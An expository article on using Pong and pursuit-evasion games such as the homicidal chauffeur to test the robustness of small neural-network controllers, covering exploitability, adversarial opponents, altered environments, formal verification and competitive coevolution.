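# Pong and pursuit-evasion games as tests of how robust small neural-network controllers are

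## What the games, the controllers and the term robustness mean

Pong is the video-game version of table tennis, and in pursuit-evasion games one agent chases another. Both are among the simplest contests in which a player has to react continually to an opponent. Since the 1990s, researchers have trained small neural networks to play these games and then looked for ways to make the networks lose. Each network serves as a *controller*, the rule that turns what an agent observes into its next action. Machine-learning researchers also call it a policy.

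A controller is robust if it keeps playing well when conditions get worse. To test this, some researchers alter what the controller observes, some train an opponent to beat it, and some change the game. A network can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so calling a controller robust means little without naming the test.

### Pong

The usual reference for the rules is the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, which covers the version for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. The agent controls the right-hand paddle and the computer controls the left. Each side gains a point when it gets the ball past the other's paddle and loses one when the ball passes its own. A game runs until one side has 21 points.

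At every step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The observation is normally the screen, which is 210 by 160 pixels with three color values each, or 100,800 numbers. Researchers can instead give the agent the console's memory, which is only 128 bytes. There are six actions: do nothing, fire, right, left, and fire combined with either direction. "Right" and "left" move the paddle up and down on this console. In the current default version, each choice lasts four frames. The emulator also repeats the previous action instead of the new one a quarter of the time, so that an agent cannot simply memorize a winning sequence of moves.

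The problem is harder than it looks for two reasons. First, a single frame shows the ball's position but not its direction, so a controller needs at least two frames, or the difference between them. Second, the point comes long after the stroke that won it.

The computer's paddle follows a short script that moves it down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025). The script never adapts, so for the agent the opponent is a fixed part of the environment, like the walls. The paddle's height also approximately matches the ball's, and some trained agents rely on this correlation.

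Two learning agents can also play Pong against each other. The Farama Foundation describes a version in which each point is worth +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. A player who holds the ball for more than two seconds without serving loses a point, and the opponent gains nothing.

### The homicidal chauffeur

Miller and Cliff (1994), in *Co-Evolution of Pursuit and Evasion I*, distinguish two forms of chase. In the asymmetric form, the roles are fixed, as when a predator hunts fleeing prey. The pursuer and evader can swap roles at any moment in the symmetric form, as when two animals fight over a territory or children play tag. Most of the experiments with small networks use the asymmetric form.

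Its best-known mathematical version comes from Rufus Isaacs, who posed it in a 1951 report for the RAND Corporation. A driver tries to run down a pedestrian on an endless flat plane. The car is faster but has a limited turning circle, while the pedestrian is slower and can change direction instantly. Isaacs called it the homicidal chauffeur. Mahapatra, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game*, write the motion as seen from the driver's seat, which takes two lines:

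$$\dot{x} = -y\,u + \mu \sin\psi$$

$$\dot{y} = x\,u - 1 + \mu \cos\psi$$

*x* is how far the evader is to the right of the car, *y* is how far ahead of it, and the dots denote rates of change. The pursuer chooses the steering *u*, from −1 (hard left) to +1 (hard right). The evader chooses its running direction ψ, measured from the car's heading. The constant μ is the evader's speed as a fraction of the car's, and is less than 1. The terms containing *u* appear because turning the car rotates the evader's position relative to it. The −1 is the car's forward motion, which brings anything ahead of it closer. Lengths are in units of the car's turning radius, and the car's speed is 1.

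The chase ends when the evader comes within a capture radius *l* of the pursuer, that is, when *x*² + *y*² ≤ *l*². Both players are scored by the time to capture, which the pursuer tries to minimize and the evader tries to maximize.

The car's greater speed does not guarantee capture, because the evader can wait until the car is very close and then step aside, so that the car has to turn around and try again. Whether the evader can keep doing this forever depends on the capture radius *l*. Working the equations backwards from the edge of the capture circle shows that the car can force a capture from every starting position only if *l* is larger than √(1 − μ²) + μ arcsin μ − 1. For an evader with half the car's speed, this threshold is about 0.13 turning radii. Mahapatra and colleagues consider only the case in which capture takes a finite time.

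Even then, the best play is not obvious. If the evader is straight ahead, the car drives straight. If it is off to one side and far enough away, the car turns hard toward it and then straightens out. But an evader just behind the car is inside its turning circle, so the driver does best to drive on, or even turn away, and come back with more room. The evader sometimes does best to run directly at the car. A controller that always steers toward its target will therefore play some positions badly.

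The survey *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (2020) credits the definitive treatment of the game to Antony Merz's doctoral thesis, and lists related games such as "two cars", in which both players have a minimum turning radius. In computer experiments, researchers usually divide time into steps and limit their number. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) uses a game called Car Tag to test controllers that a language model wrote as code. The pursuer has 1,000 steps to catch the evader. An evader caught at step *n* scores *n*/1000, and the pursuer scores 1 − *n*/1000.

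### What counts as a small controller

A neural network is made of connected units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called *weights*, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. Training means finding weights that make the network perform well. A network's size is usually measured by its number of weights.

In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, Nolfi and Floreano evolved small neural networks to control Khepera robots, which are small two-wheeled machines, in a square arena 47 centimeters across. They did most of the work in a simulator. The prey could drive twice as fast as the predator, but only the predator had a camera. The predator's network has eight inputs from infrared proximity sensors, five from the camera, and two output units, one for each wheel. Connecting every input to both output units takes 26 connections. Each output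 unit also receives the previous output of both units, which adds four more. With one threshold per output unit, 32 numbers define the network. The prey's network lacks the five camera inputs, so it has 20 connections and two thresholds, or 22 numbers.

A network that plays Pong from the Atari screen can have more than a million weights. Andrej Karpathy's *pg-pong.py*, a much-copied teaching script from 2016, crops and shrinks the screen to 80 by 80 pixels, then subtracts the previous frame to show motion. The resulting 6,400 inputs feed 200 hidden units, which feed a single output, the probability of moving up. The first layer has 6,400 × 200 = 1,280,000 weights and the second has 200, for a total of 1,280,200. Nearly all of them connect pixels to hidden units, so the network is large because it reads an image, and its size is a poor measure of how hard Pong is to play.

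*Playing Atari with Six Neurons* (2018) used a simple routine to compress the screen into a short code, which recorded which of a few dozen stored image fragments were present, and a separate network to choose the action. That network had one unit per available action, from 6 to 18, and no hidden layer. The largest version had about 3,000 connections, compared with 436,000 to 906,000 for earlier evolved Atari players. It scored 4,600 at Phoenix, where two larger controllers scored 4,041 and 1,762, but only 325 at Demon Attack, where one of those controllers scored 3,590. *Hybrid Self-Attention NEAT* (2021) used roughly 2,400 learned parameters plus the connections of a final network, and reports about four million parameters for Deep GA, a comparable system.

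The networks called "small" here range from a few dozen weights in the evolved robots to about a million in a plain Pong network, which is still far smaller than a modern language model.

### How the weights are found

Evolution needs only a final score for each network, with no feedback on individual moves. Nolfi and Floreano wrote each number in a network as eight bits, so each predator was a string of 256 bits. They started with 100 random strings, let each one play, and ranked them by how often they won. The best 20 each produced five copies, which made up the next generation. During copying, every bit had a 2 percent chance of mutating, or about five bits per predator. They repeated this for 100 generations. Evolution strategies, a related family of methods, keep a probability distribution over the weights instead of a standing population. They draw samples from the distribution and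 shift it toward the samples that scored best.

Reinforcement learning also uses the individual moves. Karpathy's script uses a simple form of the *policy gradient* method. The network outputs a probability of going up, and the program draws the actual move at random with that probability. When a point ends, the program gives each move that led to it a share of the +1 or −1. The share shrinks by 1 percent for each step back from the end of the point, so a move made 20 steps before the end gets about 82 percent of the full value. The program standardizes these shares over each game, then uses calculus to work out how each of the 1,280,200 weights affected the probability of each chosen move. Every ten games, it adjusts the weights slightly so that moves with an above-average share become more likely and the others less likely. Many good moves get a negative share because the point was lost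 much later, but over thousands of games these errors tend to cancel.

Both methods need an opponent, which can follow a fixed script, as in Atari Pong, or learn too. *Competitive coevolution* evolves two populations side by side and scores each agent by its results against the other population. Nolfi and Floreano tested each predator against the best prey of the ten previous generations, and each prey likewise against past predators. *Self-play* is a similar method in reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains against itself or, as Dharna and colleagues put it, against old versions of itself. The opposition gets harder as the agent improves, so nobody has to design a series of exercises. However, the agent's score depends on opponents that keep changing. *Neuroevolution of Collective Systems*, a textbook chapter, warns that an agent can raise its score just by exploiting weaknesses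 in its current rivals, with no guarantee that it improves in an absolute sense.

### Exploitability

An absolute measure exists for *zero-sum* games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The chase is zero-sum because every extra second for the evader is a second lost to the pursuer. Two-player Pong is also zero-sum, except for the rule about slow serves. In Car Tag the two scores add up to 1, but subtracting one half from each makes them add up to 0 without changing the game in substance.

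Every finite zero-sum game between two players has a *value*, written *v*\*. It is the average payoff that the best possible controller can guarantee itself whoever it meets. In a symmetric game the value is zero, because neither side starts with an advantage. Now take some particular controller π, hold it fixed, and let *v*(π, σ) be its average payoff against an opponent σ. The opponent that pushes this payoff lowest is the *best response* to π. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, build their measure on the resulting shortfall:

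$$\delta(\pi) = v^{*} - \min_{\sigma} v(\pi,\sigma)$$

A controller's *exploitability* is how much better the strongest possible opponent can do against it than against perfect play, so zero means that no opponent can do better. Timbers and colleagues average this value over the two player positions.

In a simplified rally, for example, the opponent aims at the top, middle or bottom of the goal line, and the controller commits to guarding the top or the bottom. If the shot goes to the top or bottom, the controller wins the point if it guessed correctly and loses it otherwise. A shot at the middle starts a rally that each side is equally likely to win, so it is worth 0. The entries are the controller's average payoffs.

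| Controller | Opponent aims top | Opponent aims middle | Opponent aims bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards top | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Guards bottom | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Guards top 50% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guards top 80% of the time | +0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

The even-handed controller gets 0 on average whatever its opponent does, and no controller can guarantee more, so the value of the game is 0. The controller that favors the top gets an average of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (+1) = −0.6 against an opponent that always aims low. That opponent is the best response to this controller, so the controller's exploitability is 0 − (−0.6) = 0.6.

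The opponent that does this damage loses every time to anyone who guards the bottom, so it is not a good player overall. A best response is the strategy that wins the most against one particular player, so testing a controller against a strong general player is a poor substitute for testing it against the best response to it. Timbers and colleagues saw this in Leduc poker, a miniature card game, where a network trained by reinforcement learning lost 0.72 a game to a near-perfect opponent. A best response to the network would have won about 2.4 a game, slightly more than a best response wins against a player who acts at random.

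Finding a best response is in principle a one-player problem, because a victim whose rule is fixed becomes part of the environment. The attacker can train against it as an agent would train against the Pong script. But finding the exact best response means searching the whole tree of possible games, which can be too large to search. Two-player no-limit poker, for example, has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Researchers therefore train an attacker and report how well it does.

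Testing a controller against a particular attacker gives a lower bound on its exploitability, δ(π). By definition, no attacker *a* can reduce the victim's payoff below what the best response leaves it, so *v*\* − *v*(π, *a*) cannot exceed δ(π). The controller that guards the top 80 percent of the time has an exploitability of 0.6. An attacker that has learned to aim only at the top and the middle gains nothing against it, so the experimenter records an exploitability of 0. An attacker that divides its shots evenly between the middle and the bottom wins 0.3 a point.

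The gap also appears in experiments. Timbers and colleagues attacked simple poker players whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. Against a player that always calls, their learned attacker found 69 percent of the exploitability, while an older, hand-built poker heuristic found 99 percent. Against a player that acts at random, the learned attacker found 99 percent and the heuristic 65 percent. Which attacker comes closer depends on the victim, and in a large game nobody knows the true figure. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes its trained exploiter's result as a lower-bound estimate, as does *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which studies a program that plays Liar's Poker.

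A successful attack shows that the controller is at least as exploitable as the measured result, give or take the noise from playing a finite number of games. If an attack fails, a longer training run or a different method might still have succeeded, so the failure proves nothing about the worst case.

Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They therefore suggest also looking at how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win.

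### Three kinds of test

Exploitability concerns opponents who keep to the rules. Much of the literature on robustness tests something else.

In an *observation attack*, the tester changes what the victim sees but not the game itself. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) models this as a small disturbance *a* added to the victim's input, so the victim acts on *s* + *a* when the true state is *s*. In Pong, that could mean changing the brightness of some pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The attacker needs access to the victim's sensors or the data they produce.

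*Adversarial Policies* (2019) notes that an agent sharing a world with others can change what they observe only through its own actions. An *adversarial policy* is an opponent trained to beat one fixed victim using only legal moves. The opponent's position is part of what the victim sees, so it still influences the victim's input, but it can only produce observations that could occur in a real game. Exploitability applies to this kind of test.

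The remaining option is to change the environment. HackAtari, a set of altered Atari games by Blüml and colleagues, does this by overwriting the console's memory while a game runs. In its "LazyEnemy" version of Pong, the computer's paddle stands still whenever the ball is moving toward the agent. This test involves no adversary and no search for the most damaging change. HackAtari has more than 224 variations across 33 games, and most of them make the game easier. Blüml and colleagues chose simplifications deliberately, because if people play the altered game as well as before and the agent does not, added difficulty cannot explain the agent's worse play.

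A network can pass one of the three tests and fail another. A Pong controller with zero exploitability, meaning that no legal opponent could outplay it, might still miss every ball if the pixels it sees change slightly, because exploitability is defined for a controller that sees the true screen. Another controller may play well despite noisy pixels and a frozen enemy paddle, but have a habit, such as favoring the top of the goal, that shows only when an opponent learns to aim low.

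## The case for small games as controlled experiments

The argument for small games is mainly practical. Two simulated vehicles can finish a chase in under a second, so an experimenter can run it thousands of times, then change one rule and run it again. The computer can log each player's every input and action. Mathematicians also know the best possible play for a few of these games, which provides a fixed standard that large games rarely offer.

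Sun, Chang and colleagues (2023) argue in *MatrixWorld* that testing an idea or tuning a setting in a video game such as StarCraft II takes a great deal of computing. In a chase on a small grid, researchers can check the idea quickly and understand why it worked. They also accept that the game limits what players can learn, a point that critics of toy settings build on. For example, players cannot learn to use tools in a chase that has none.

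### Why study chases

In 1994, Miller and Cliff proposed evolving controllers in simulation to study chases, partly because mathematicians could solve only simplified versions. The theory that grew out of Isaacs's work usually assumed two players with fixed roles, constant speeds, perfect information and no randomness in how they move. Mathematicians could relax one or two of these assumptions at a time, but relaxing all of them made the game too complex to solve. The theory also assumed that players decide instantly, which no animal or robot does.

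They also considered chases unusually demanding for such simple games. Each player must continuously control its movement against an opponent that "will ruthlessly exploit any delay, uncertainty, or error". A slow or brittle controller soon fails, so a chase is a kind of robustness test.

Chases are also among the simplest contests in which being unpredictable can help. Game theorists call a fixed choice for each situation a *pure strategy*, and a set of probabilities over such choices a *mixed strategy*. Guarding the top and bottom of the goal with equal probability, as in the simplified rally, is a mixed strategy. Mixing can also help in a chase when the players must choose their moves without knowing each other's. Neither player needs to randomize unless every pair of pure strategies gives at least one of them a reason to switch, in which case the best play is mixed.

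Miller and Cliff cite studies in which mixed strategies were optimal for a chase on a grid, and others in which they beat every known guidance law in simulated air combat. Some aircraft carry systems that generate erratic flight paths for this reason. In an experiment with bats, moths that tumbled unpredictably had a 40 percent higher escape rate than moths that did not. In a game where the optimal strategy is mixed, a neural-network controller that always makes the same move in the same position can be exploited to some degree, however well its designers trained it.

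### Reynolds's game of tag

*Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag*, by Reynolds, describes one of the first such experiments, also from 1994. Its players were short computer programs rather than neural networks, but the same design can be used with neural networks. Two vehicles move at constant speed on an empty plane and can turn by any amount at each step. In most runs the pursuer is 25 percent faster. When the pursuer gets within one vehicle length of the other player, the two swap roles. Each program receives its opponent's position and its own current role, and returns a turning angle.

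Reynolds started with random programs and bred new ones by splicing together pieces of the more successful programs. Each new program played four games of tag against each of six opponents drawn at random from the current population. A game lasted 25 steps, and a player's score was the share of steps when that player was not "it". The 24 games together took 7 to 12 seconds on a Macintosh of the time.

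Such scores do not show absolute improvement, but Reynolds could measure it separately because the best play is known. The vehicles have no momentum, so the pursuer should turn straight toward the evader, and the evader should turn directly away. He wrote a player that did this and kept it out of the breeding. In the run he analyzed most closely, this optimal player at first avoided being "it" 93 percent of the time. After 22,000 new programs, its score had dropped to about 60 percent, and it later drifted between 55 and 60 percent. One of the best evolved programs then played 100 games against it and scored 49.3 percent, where an equally good player would average 50.

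The result shows real improvement against a fixed standard, but not that the evolved program was hard to exploit, because the optimal player is not necessarily the best response to it. The program had so few inputs that Reynolds could draw its entire behavior as two maps, one for pursuit and one for evasion, with arrows showing how it would turn for any position of the opponent. It steered almost optimally when the evader was ahead of it or the pursuer behind it. Its responses to an opponent off to the side were less orderly, though ordinary rivals seldom exploited this. An opponent trained to stay at its side might have beaten it, but Reynolds did not train one.

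A small game allows clean comparisons, but only if the experimenter changes one thing at a time. When Reynolds gave both players the same speed, competent evaders could always get away, and pursuit stopped improving much. But that run also used five times as many programs as the one described above, and no mutation. He ran each of his seven set-ups once, and noted that more runs would be needed to say which changes made the problem harder.

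### Working backwards from capture

Reynolds's optimal player was easy to write because his vehicles were simple. The best play on a map of streets is much less obvious, but a computer can find it by starting from the positions where the chase is over and working backwards. This is a form of *dynamic programming*, which solves a large problem by first solving the smaller ones it depends on.

The map is a graph, meaning a set of junctions with streets between them. At each step, every player moves to a neighboring junction or stays put. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Policy Generalization*, give an algorithm that fills in a table *D*(*p*, *e*): the number of steps that pursuers at *p* need to catch an evader at *e* if the evader does everything right. Positions that count as a capture get 0. Every other entry follows the rule

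$$D(p,e) = 1 + \min_{p'} \max_{e'} D(p',e')$$

where *p*′ is any position that the pursuers can reach in one step and *e*′ any junction that the evader can reach. The pursuers pick the move that leaves the evader the least time, and the evader picks the reply that gains the most. If the algorithm never reaches a position, its entry stays infinite.

Take five junctions in a row, A–B–C–D–E, with one pursuer who makes a capture by reaching the evader's junction or one next to it.

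| Pursuer at | Evader at A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Filling in the table starts with the zeros. With the pursuer at C and the evader at E, the pursuer steps to D. The evader can then only be at D or E, and both count as captures, so the entry is 1. With the pursuer at B and the evader at D, the pursuer steps to C. The evader's best reply is to run to E, which gives a position already listed as 1, so this entry is 2. With the pursuer at A and the evader at C, the pursuer steps to B, the evader runs to D, and the entry is 3. The rows for D and E mirror those for B and A. A perfect evader makes the move that leads to the highest entry in the table.

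Adding a street from E to A turns the row into a ring. With the pursuer at A and the evader at C, the evader can escape forever if it sees the pursuer's move before choosing its own. If the pursuer goes to B, the evader goes to D, and if the pursuer goes to E, the evader stays at C. Either way they are two junctions apart again, so the table's entry is infinite.

If both sides move at the same time, the evader no longer has a safe move. Running to D fails if the pursuer goes to E, and staying at C fails if the pursuer goes to B. An evader that tosses a coin between the two is caught at most half the time at each step, and a pursuer that tosses a coin between B and E succeeds exactly half the time, so with best play the chase lasts two steps on average. The table's "infinite" is wrong here because the algorithm considers only pure strategies. Lu, Zhang and colleagues prove that their table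 gives perfect play for simultaneous moves if some pair of pure strategies exists from which neither side gains by switching. Lu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *R2PS*, prove that the same table is exactly right, without that condition, when the evader sees the pursuers' move before choosing its own.

### Testing pursuers against a perfect evader

The table takes a long time to compute because it needs an entry for every combination of positions. Lu, Shi and colleagues needed 101 seconds for two pursuers on a map of Times Square with 1,805 junctions, and would have to start again if a street closed. A trained network chose its moves in about a hundredth of a second. Both papers therefore use exact tables on some maps to train a network, then test it on maps not used in training. The games are small, but the networks are larger than the evolved ones of the 1990s.

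Lu, Zhang and colleagues trained their pursuit network on graphs made from 76 computer-generated maps. The opponent was always the perfect evader for the current map, so the network could not succeed by exploiting a weak opponent's bad habit. Because a network early in training almost never catches a perfect evader, the training also rewarded it for choosing the move perfect pursuers would make. Dropping this guidance slowed learning, and training on imitation alone produced weaker pursuers.

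The test used ten new maps, including a plain grid, the board of the game Scotland Yard and the streets around several landmarks. Two pursuers had 128 steps for one of them to get next to the evader, and each figure is an average over 500 chases. Perfect pursuers always succeeded. The trained network caught the perfect evader in 60 to 100 percent of chases, depending on the map. Pursuers that simply took the shortest path to the evader caught it in 2 to 100 percent of chases, and in less than 20 percent on eight of the ten maps.

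A success rate against a perfect opponent is much clearer than a win rate against whatever rivals were available. It shows, for instance, that the 60 percent on the worst map could have been 100. But it does not measure exploitability. Lu, Zhang and colleagues also trained evaders specifically to beat their network, and these did about as well as the perfect evader. They describe such evaders as hard to train, so this result may reflect the limits of the attack as much as the robustness of the pursuers. The test maps had roughly 100 to 230 junctions, which gives at most about 12 million positions for three players. Computing the exact best response to the network on these maps therefore looks feasible, and would have measured its exploitability exactly.

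Lu, Shi and colleagues made the game harder for the pursuers by letting them see the evader only when it was within two steps of one of them, while the evader saw everything. The pursuers' network used a continually updated list of where the evader could be, with a probability for each junction. The table gives the percentage of chases the trained pursuers won on five of the ten maps, against three different evaders.

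| Map | Perfect evader, moves at the same time | Perfect evader, moves second | Evader trained to beat these pursuers, moves second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Eiffel Tower | 100 | 100 | 55 |
| Times Square | 100 | 95 | 27 |
| Sagrada Familia | 96 | 20 | 20 |
| Hollywood Walk of Fame | 90 | 38 | 10 |

The first two columns come close to the controlled experiment that defenders of small games have in mind, because the pursuers and maps are the same and only the order of moves differs. Seeing the pursuers' move in advance made almost no difference at Times Square and a very large difference at Sagrada Familia. In another comparison, when the pursuers updated their list of possible positions every second step instead of every step, their success rate against the trained evader on the grid fell from 100 to 60 percent.

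The last column is more of a problem for the idea of an exact yardstick. At Times Square the pursuers beat the "perfect" evader 95 percent of the time but the trained one only 27 percent. The table of capture times assumes that pursuers see the whole map, so an evader that follows it plays as if it could not hide. The trained evader could learn to exploit the pursuers' limited vision. Testing only against the "perfect" evader would have made these pursuers look nearly unbeatable there.

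### The boundary between escape and capture

Vehicles that move continuously have infinitely many positions, so a table of them is impossible. The equivalent is a *value function*, which gives each position a number. Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues (2025), in *MADR*, start from a margin ℓ(*x*), which in a simple chase is the distance between the players minus the capture radius. The evader wants the smallest margin during the chase to be as large as possible, and the pursuer wants it to be as small as possible:

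$$V(x,t) = \min_{\text{pursuer}}\ \max_{\text{evader}}\ \min_{s \in [t,T]} \ell(x(s))$$

Here *x* is the current position, *t* the current time and *T* the end of the chase. If *V* is positive, the evader can stay out of reach until *T* whatever the pursuer does. If it is zero or negative, the pursuer can force a capture. Both players can also use the value function to steer, the evader in the direction in which *V* rises fastest and the pursuer in the direction in which it falls fastest.

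The standard way to compute *V* is to divide the space of positions into a grid and work backwards in time, as on the street map. The grid grows exponentially with the number of variables and becomes impractical beyond about six. DeepReach, an earlier method, trains a neural network to satisfy the equation that the true value function obeys at every point. MADR also trains the network on examples it generates. From a random position, it tries many control sequences for one player while the other follows the network's current estimate of *V*, and it keeps the best result as a training target. It then repeats this with the roles reversed. The network has three layers of 512 units, or roughly half a million weights.

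The main test is a version of the "two cars" game. Both vehicles drive at 0.5 meters per second with the same limit on turning, the capture radius is 0.36 meters, and the chase lasts three seconds. This game is just small enough to solve on a grid. In the grid solution, the pursuer can force a capture from 7.51 percent of the positions in the tested region. The figure is 7.82 percent for MADR, 4.60 percent for DeepReach, and 0.37 percent for ISAACS, a reinforcement learning method that trains a controller and an adversary together. The DeepReach and ISAACS errors are dangerous because these networks treat many losing positions as safe.

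Teoh and colleagues also report how much each method's answer overlaps with the grid solution. MADR scores 0.997, and ISAACS scores 0.928 despite finding only about a twentieth of the region where capture is possible. These scores are consistent with an overlap of the *safe* regions, which make up more than 90 percent of the space. Almost any answer would score well on that measure, so the sizes of the capture regions are more informative.

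In another test, 100 chases started from positions where, according to the grid solution, the evader could only just get away. The pursuer followed the grid solution. It caught MADR's evader 17 times, the ISAACS evader 60 times and the DeepReach evader 71 times. An evader that also followed the grid solution should have escaped every time, but the pursuer caught it 10 times. The starting positions were very close to the boundary between escape and capture, where small errors from the grid and the time steps probably matter. The grid solution is therefore an imperfect benchmark, and the 17 captures of MADR's evader are better compared with 10 than with 0.

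The same game was also played on two TurtleBots, small wheeled robots, for up to 500 seconds, although the networks had been trained on a three-second horizon. Capture times were averaged over only six starting positions. The grid pursuer took 31 seconds to catch the grid evader and 15 to catch MADR's evader. MADR's pursuer took 84 seconds to catch the grid evader, because its value function gave little guidance when no capture was within reach. Teoh and colleagues added a second rule to keep the pursuer close to the evader in those cases, and the time fell to 37 seconds. They describe the results as comparable to optimal play, which seems fair for the pursuer with the extra rule, but MADR's evader lasted only about half as long as the grid evader against the grid pursuer.

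MADR also runs on a chase between two drones, which has 20 variables. Its evader escaped every rival pursuer in at least 99 percent of one-second simulated chases. But nobody can compute the exact solution of this game, so MADR can be compared only with other approximate methods. Exact solutions stop being available at about the level of complexity where the robots become interesting.

### Proofs about small controllers

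All the tests so far consist of playing games, and a finite number of games cannot rule out a failure in the next one. For small networks, researchers can sometimes prove that no failure exists. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) lists two main ways to prove this. One is to find a certificate, a mathematical function whose properties imply that the system stays safe. The other is *reachability analysis*, which calculates every state the system could reach.

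Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, take the second route. Their model of a controlled system is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \big(F(x_t) + B\,u(x_t) + \varepsilon\big)\,\delta$$

where *x* is the state, *F* describes how the system moves by itself, *u* is the network's output, *B* is how that output acts on the system, and δ is the length of a time step. The term ε is a disturbance, which can take any value within a fixed set and can change at every step. Their program, CLIPPER, starts with a box that contains all the permitted starting states. It then calculates a box that is certain to contain every state that could follow, and repeats this to the end of the run. If no box touches the unsafe states and one of them lies entirely inside the goal, the proof is complete.

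The boxes are always somewhat too large, since they have to include everything that might happen. If a box overlaps the unsafe region, the real system may still be safe, so the result is "inconclusive". CLIPPER then splits the problem into smaller pieces, calculates tighter boxes for them, and checks each piece.

The required property is true in eight of the 12 tasks in a 2025 benchmark set, and CLIPPER proved it in six of those eight. For a simple wheeled vehicle over 50 steps, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, while two similar earlier programs took more than one hour and more than four hours. It failed on a quadrotor with 12 state variables, but also on a spacecraft docking task with only four, so the number of state variables is not the only obstacle.

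Such a proof covers every start in the given set and every permitted disturbance, far more than any number of test games could cover. But it holds only for the stated number of steps and only for the model. If the real vehicle slips or its sensors lag in a way that the model leaves out, the proof does not apply. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists the assumption of known dynamics among the field's open problems.

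Small games also help distinguish proofs about a whole run from the more common proofs about a single decision. A single-decision proof might establish that a robot with an obstacle straight ahead never chooses "forward", even if its sensor readings are slightly off. This rules out small observation attacks that would change the decision at that moment. Small errors can still add up over many steps, so a controller that passes this test everywhere may still collide with something.

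In principle, a whole-run proof could also settle questions about opponents. To check an evading network, one could treat the pursuer as the disturbance, with ε as any velocity up to the pursuer's top speed. A proof that the two never come within the capture radius would then hold for every possible pursuer, including the best response. This would give an upper bound on exploitability, whereas an attack gives a lower bound. But the boxes grow faster when the disturbance has more freedom, and an opponent has a lot. None of the 12 benchmark tasks is a game between two players. Marzari and colleagues write that strategic opponents fundamentally change both what a proof has to mean and how hard it is to compute.

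*Reinforcement learning in pursuit-evasion differential game* (2025) proves, under three stated assumptions, that its learned pursuer always stays within a set of safe states. The proof applies to the network's output plus two correcting terms, not to the network alone. It guarantees safety but not capture, so it does not show how well the pursuer plays.

A proof is harder to obtain for Pong, because a network that reads the screen takes thousands of pixel values as input, and the proof would also need an exact model of how each state of the game appears on the screen. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) says the main weakness of reachability analysis is that the problem grows with the number of variables. It tries to reduce the computation by combining the usual forward calculation with one that works backwards.

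## The case that competition breeds robust controllers

So far, opponents have mostly served to measure how good a controller is, but they can also train it. If predators get better at hunting, only the prey that can escape them survive, so the prey improve too, which makes hunting harder again. Biologists call this an arms race. Many researchers hope the same process can turn simple networks into robust ones.

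Competition is appealing partly because its difficulty adjusts to the players' skill, as Simione and Nolfi (2019) point out in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*. A pursuer with random weights learns almost nothing from a perfect evader, because every variant of it fails and gets the same score. Against an equally clumsy evader, some variants do better than others, and evolution can build on them. The evaders improve along with the pursuers, so the experimenter does not need an expert opponent, or even an idea of what good play looks like. Reynolds took this insight from Pete Angeline, whose tic-tac-toe programs evolved by playing one another in knockout tournaments.

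Competition's effect on robustness is less obvious than its effect on skill. The idea is that rivals will find any weakness. Those that exploit it score well and multiply, and the weakness dies out. But this makes controllers harder to beat only if they keep their old skills while they learn new ones. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2004) gives the example of a robot that dodges left until its opponents learn to block that side. If it switches to dodging right, the opponents can switch too, and it has gained nothing. If it learns to dodge either way as needed, it has become more robust.

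In 1979, the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs wrote about such arms races and did not expect all of them to escalate. One side might drive the other extinct or reach its best possible form first. Both might get stuck where no small change helps, or cycle endlessly.

### The basic algorithm

The usual version has two populations, such as predators and prey:

1. Create both populations with random weights.
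2. Choose some prey as opponents for the predators.
3. Let every predator play each of these opponents, and average its scores.
4. Copy the highest-scoring predators, with small random changes, to make the next generation.
5. Do the same for the prey, with predators as opponents.
6. Save the best predator and the best prey, and go back to step 2.

In a symmetric game, a single population can play against itself. The main design decision is how to choose the opponents in step 2. The table compares the common choices for a population of 100, assuming one game per pairing.

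| Opponents | Games per generation | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Latest champion of the other side | 100 | Players specialize against one opponent |
| Champions of the last ten generations | 1,000 | Players can forget how to beat older opponents |
| All past champions (a "hall of fame") | 10,000 after 100 generations, and rising | Players can become too closely fitted to the archive |
| The whole current population of the other side | 10,000 | High cost, and no older opponents |
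| New random opponents | Depends on the sample | Opponents never get better |

Researchers disagree about how well the hall of fame works. Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada write in *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots* that it produces steady progress and makes coevolution a very robust optimization method. Simione and Nolfi agree that players keep improving against the archived champions, but report that robots trained this way ended up less effective than robots trained without the archive, possibly because its growth made evolution settle too early on a mediocre strategy. A common compromise is to train against a mix of current champions and a random sample of old ones.

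### Predator and prey robots

The Khepera robots described earlier, with their tiny networks, are a classic test of the argument. The prey is faster than the predator but nearly blind. Floreano and colleagues report that its infrared sensors detect a wall from about 3 centimeters away, and the predator, which reflects less light, from only about 1 centimeter. The predator's camera has a field of view of only 36 degrees, but within that angle it can see the prey anywhere in the arena as a black spot against the white walls.

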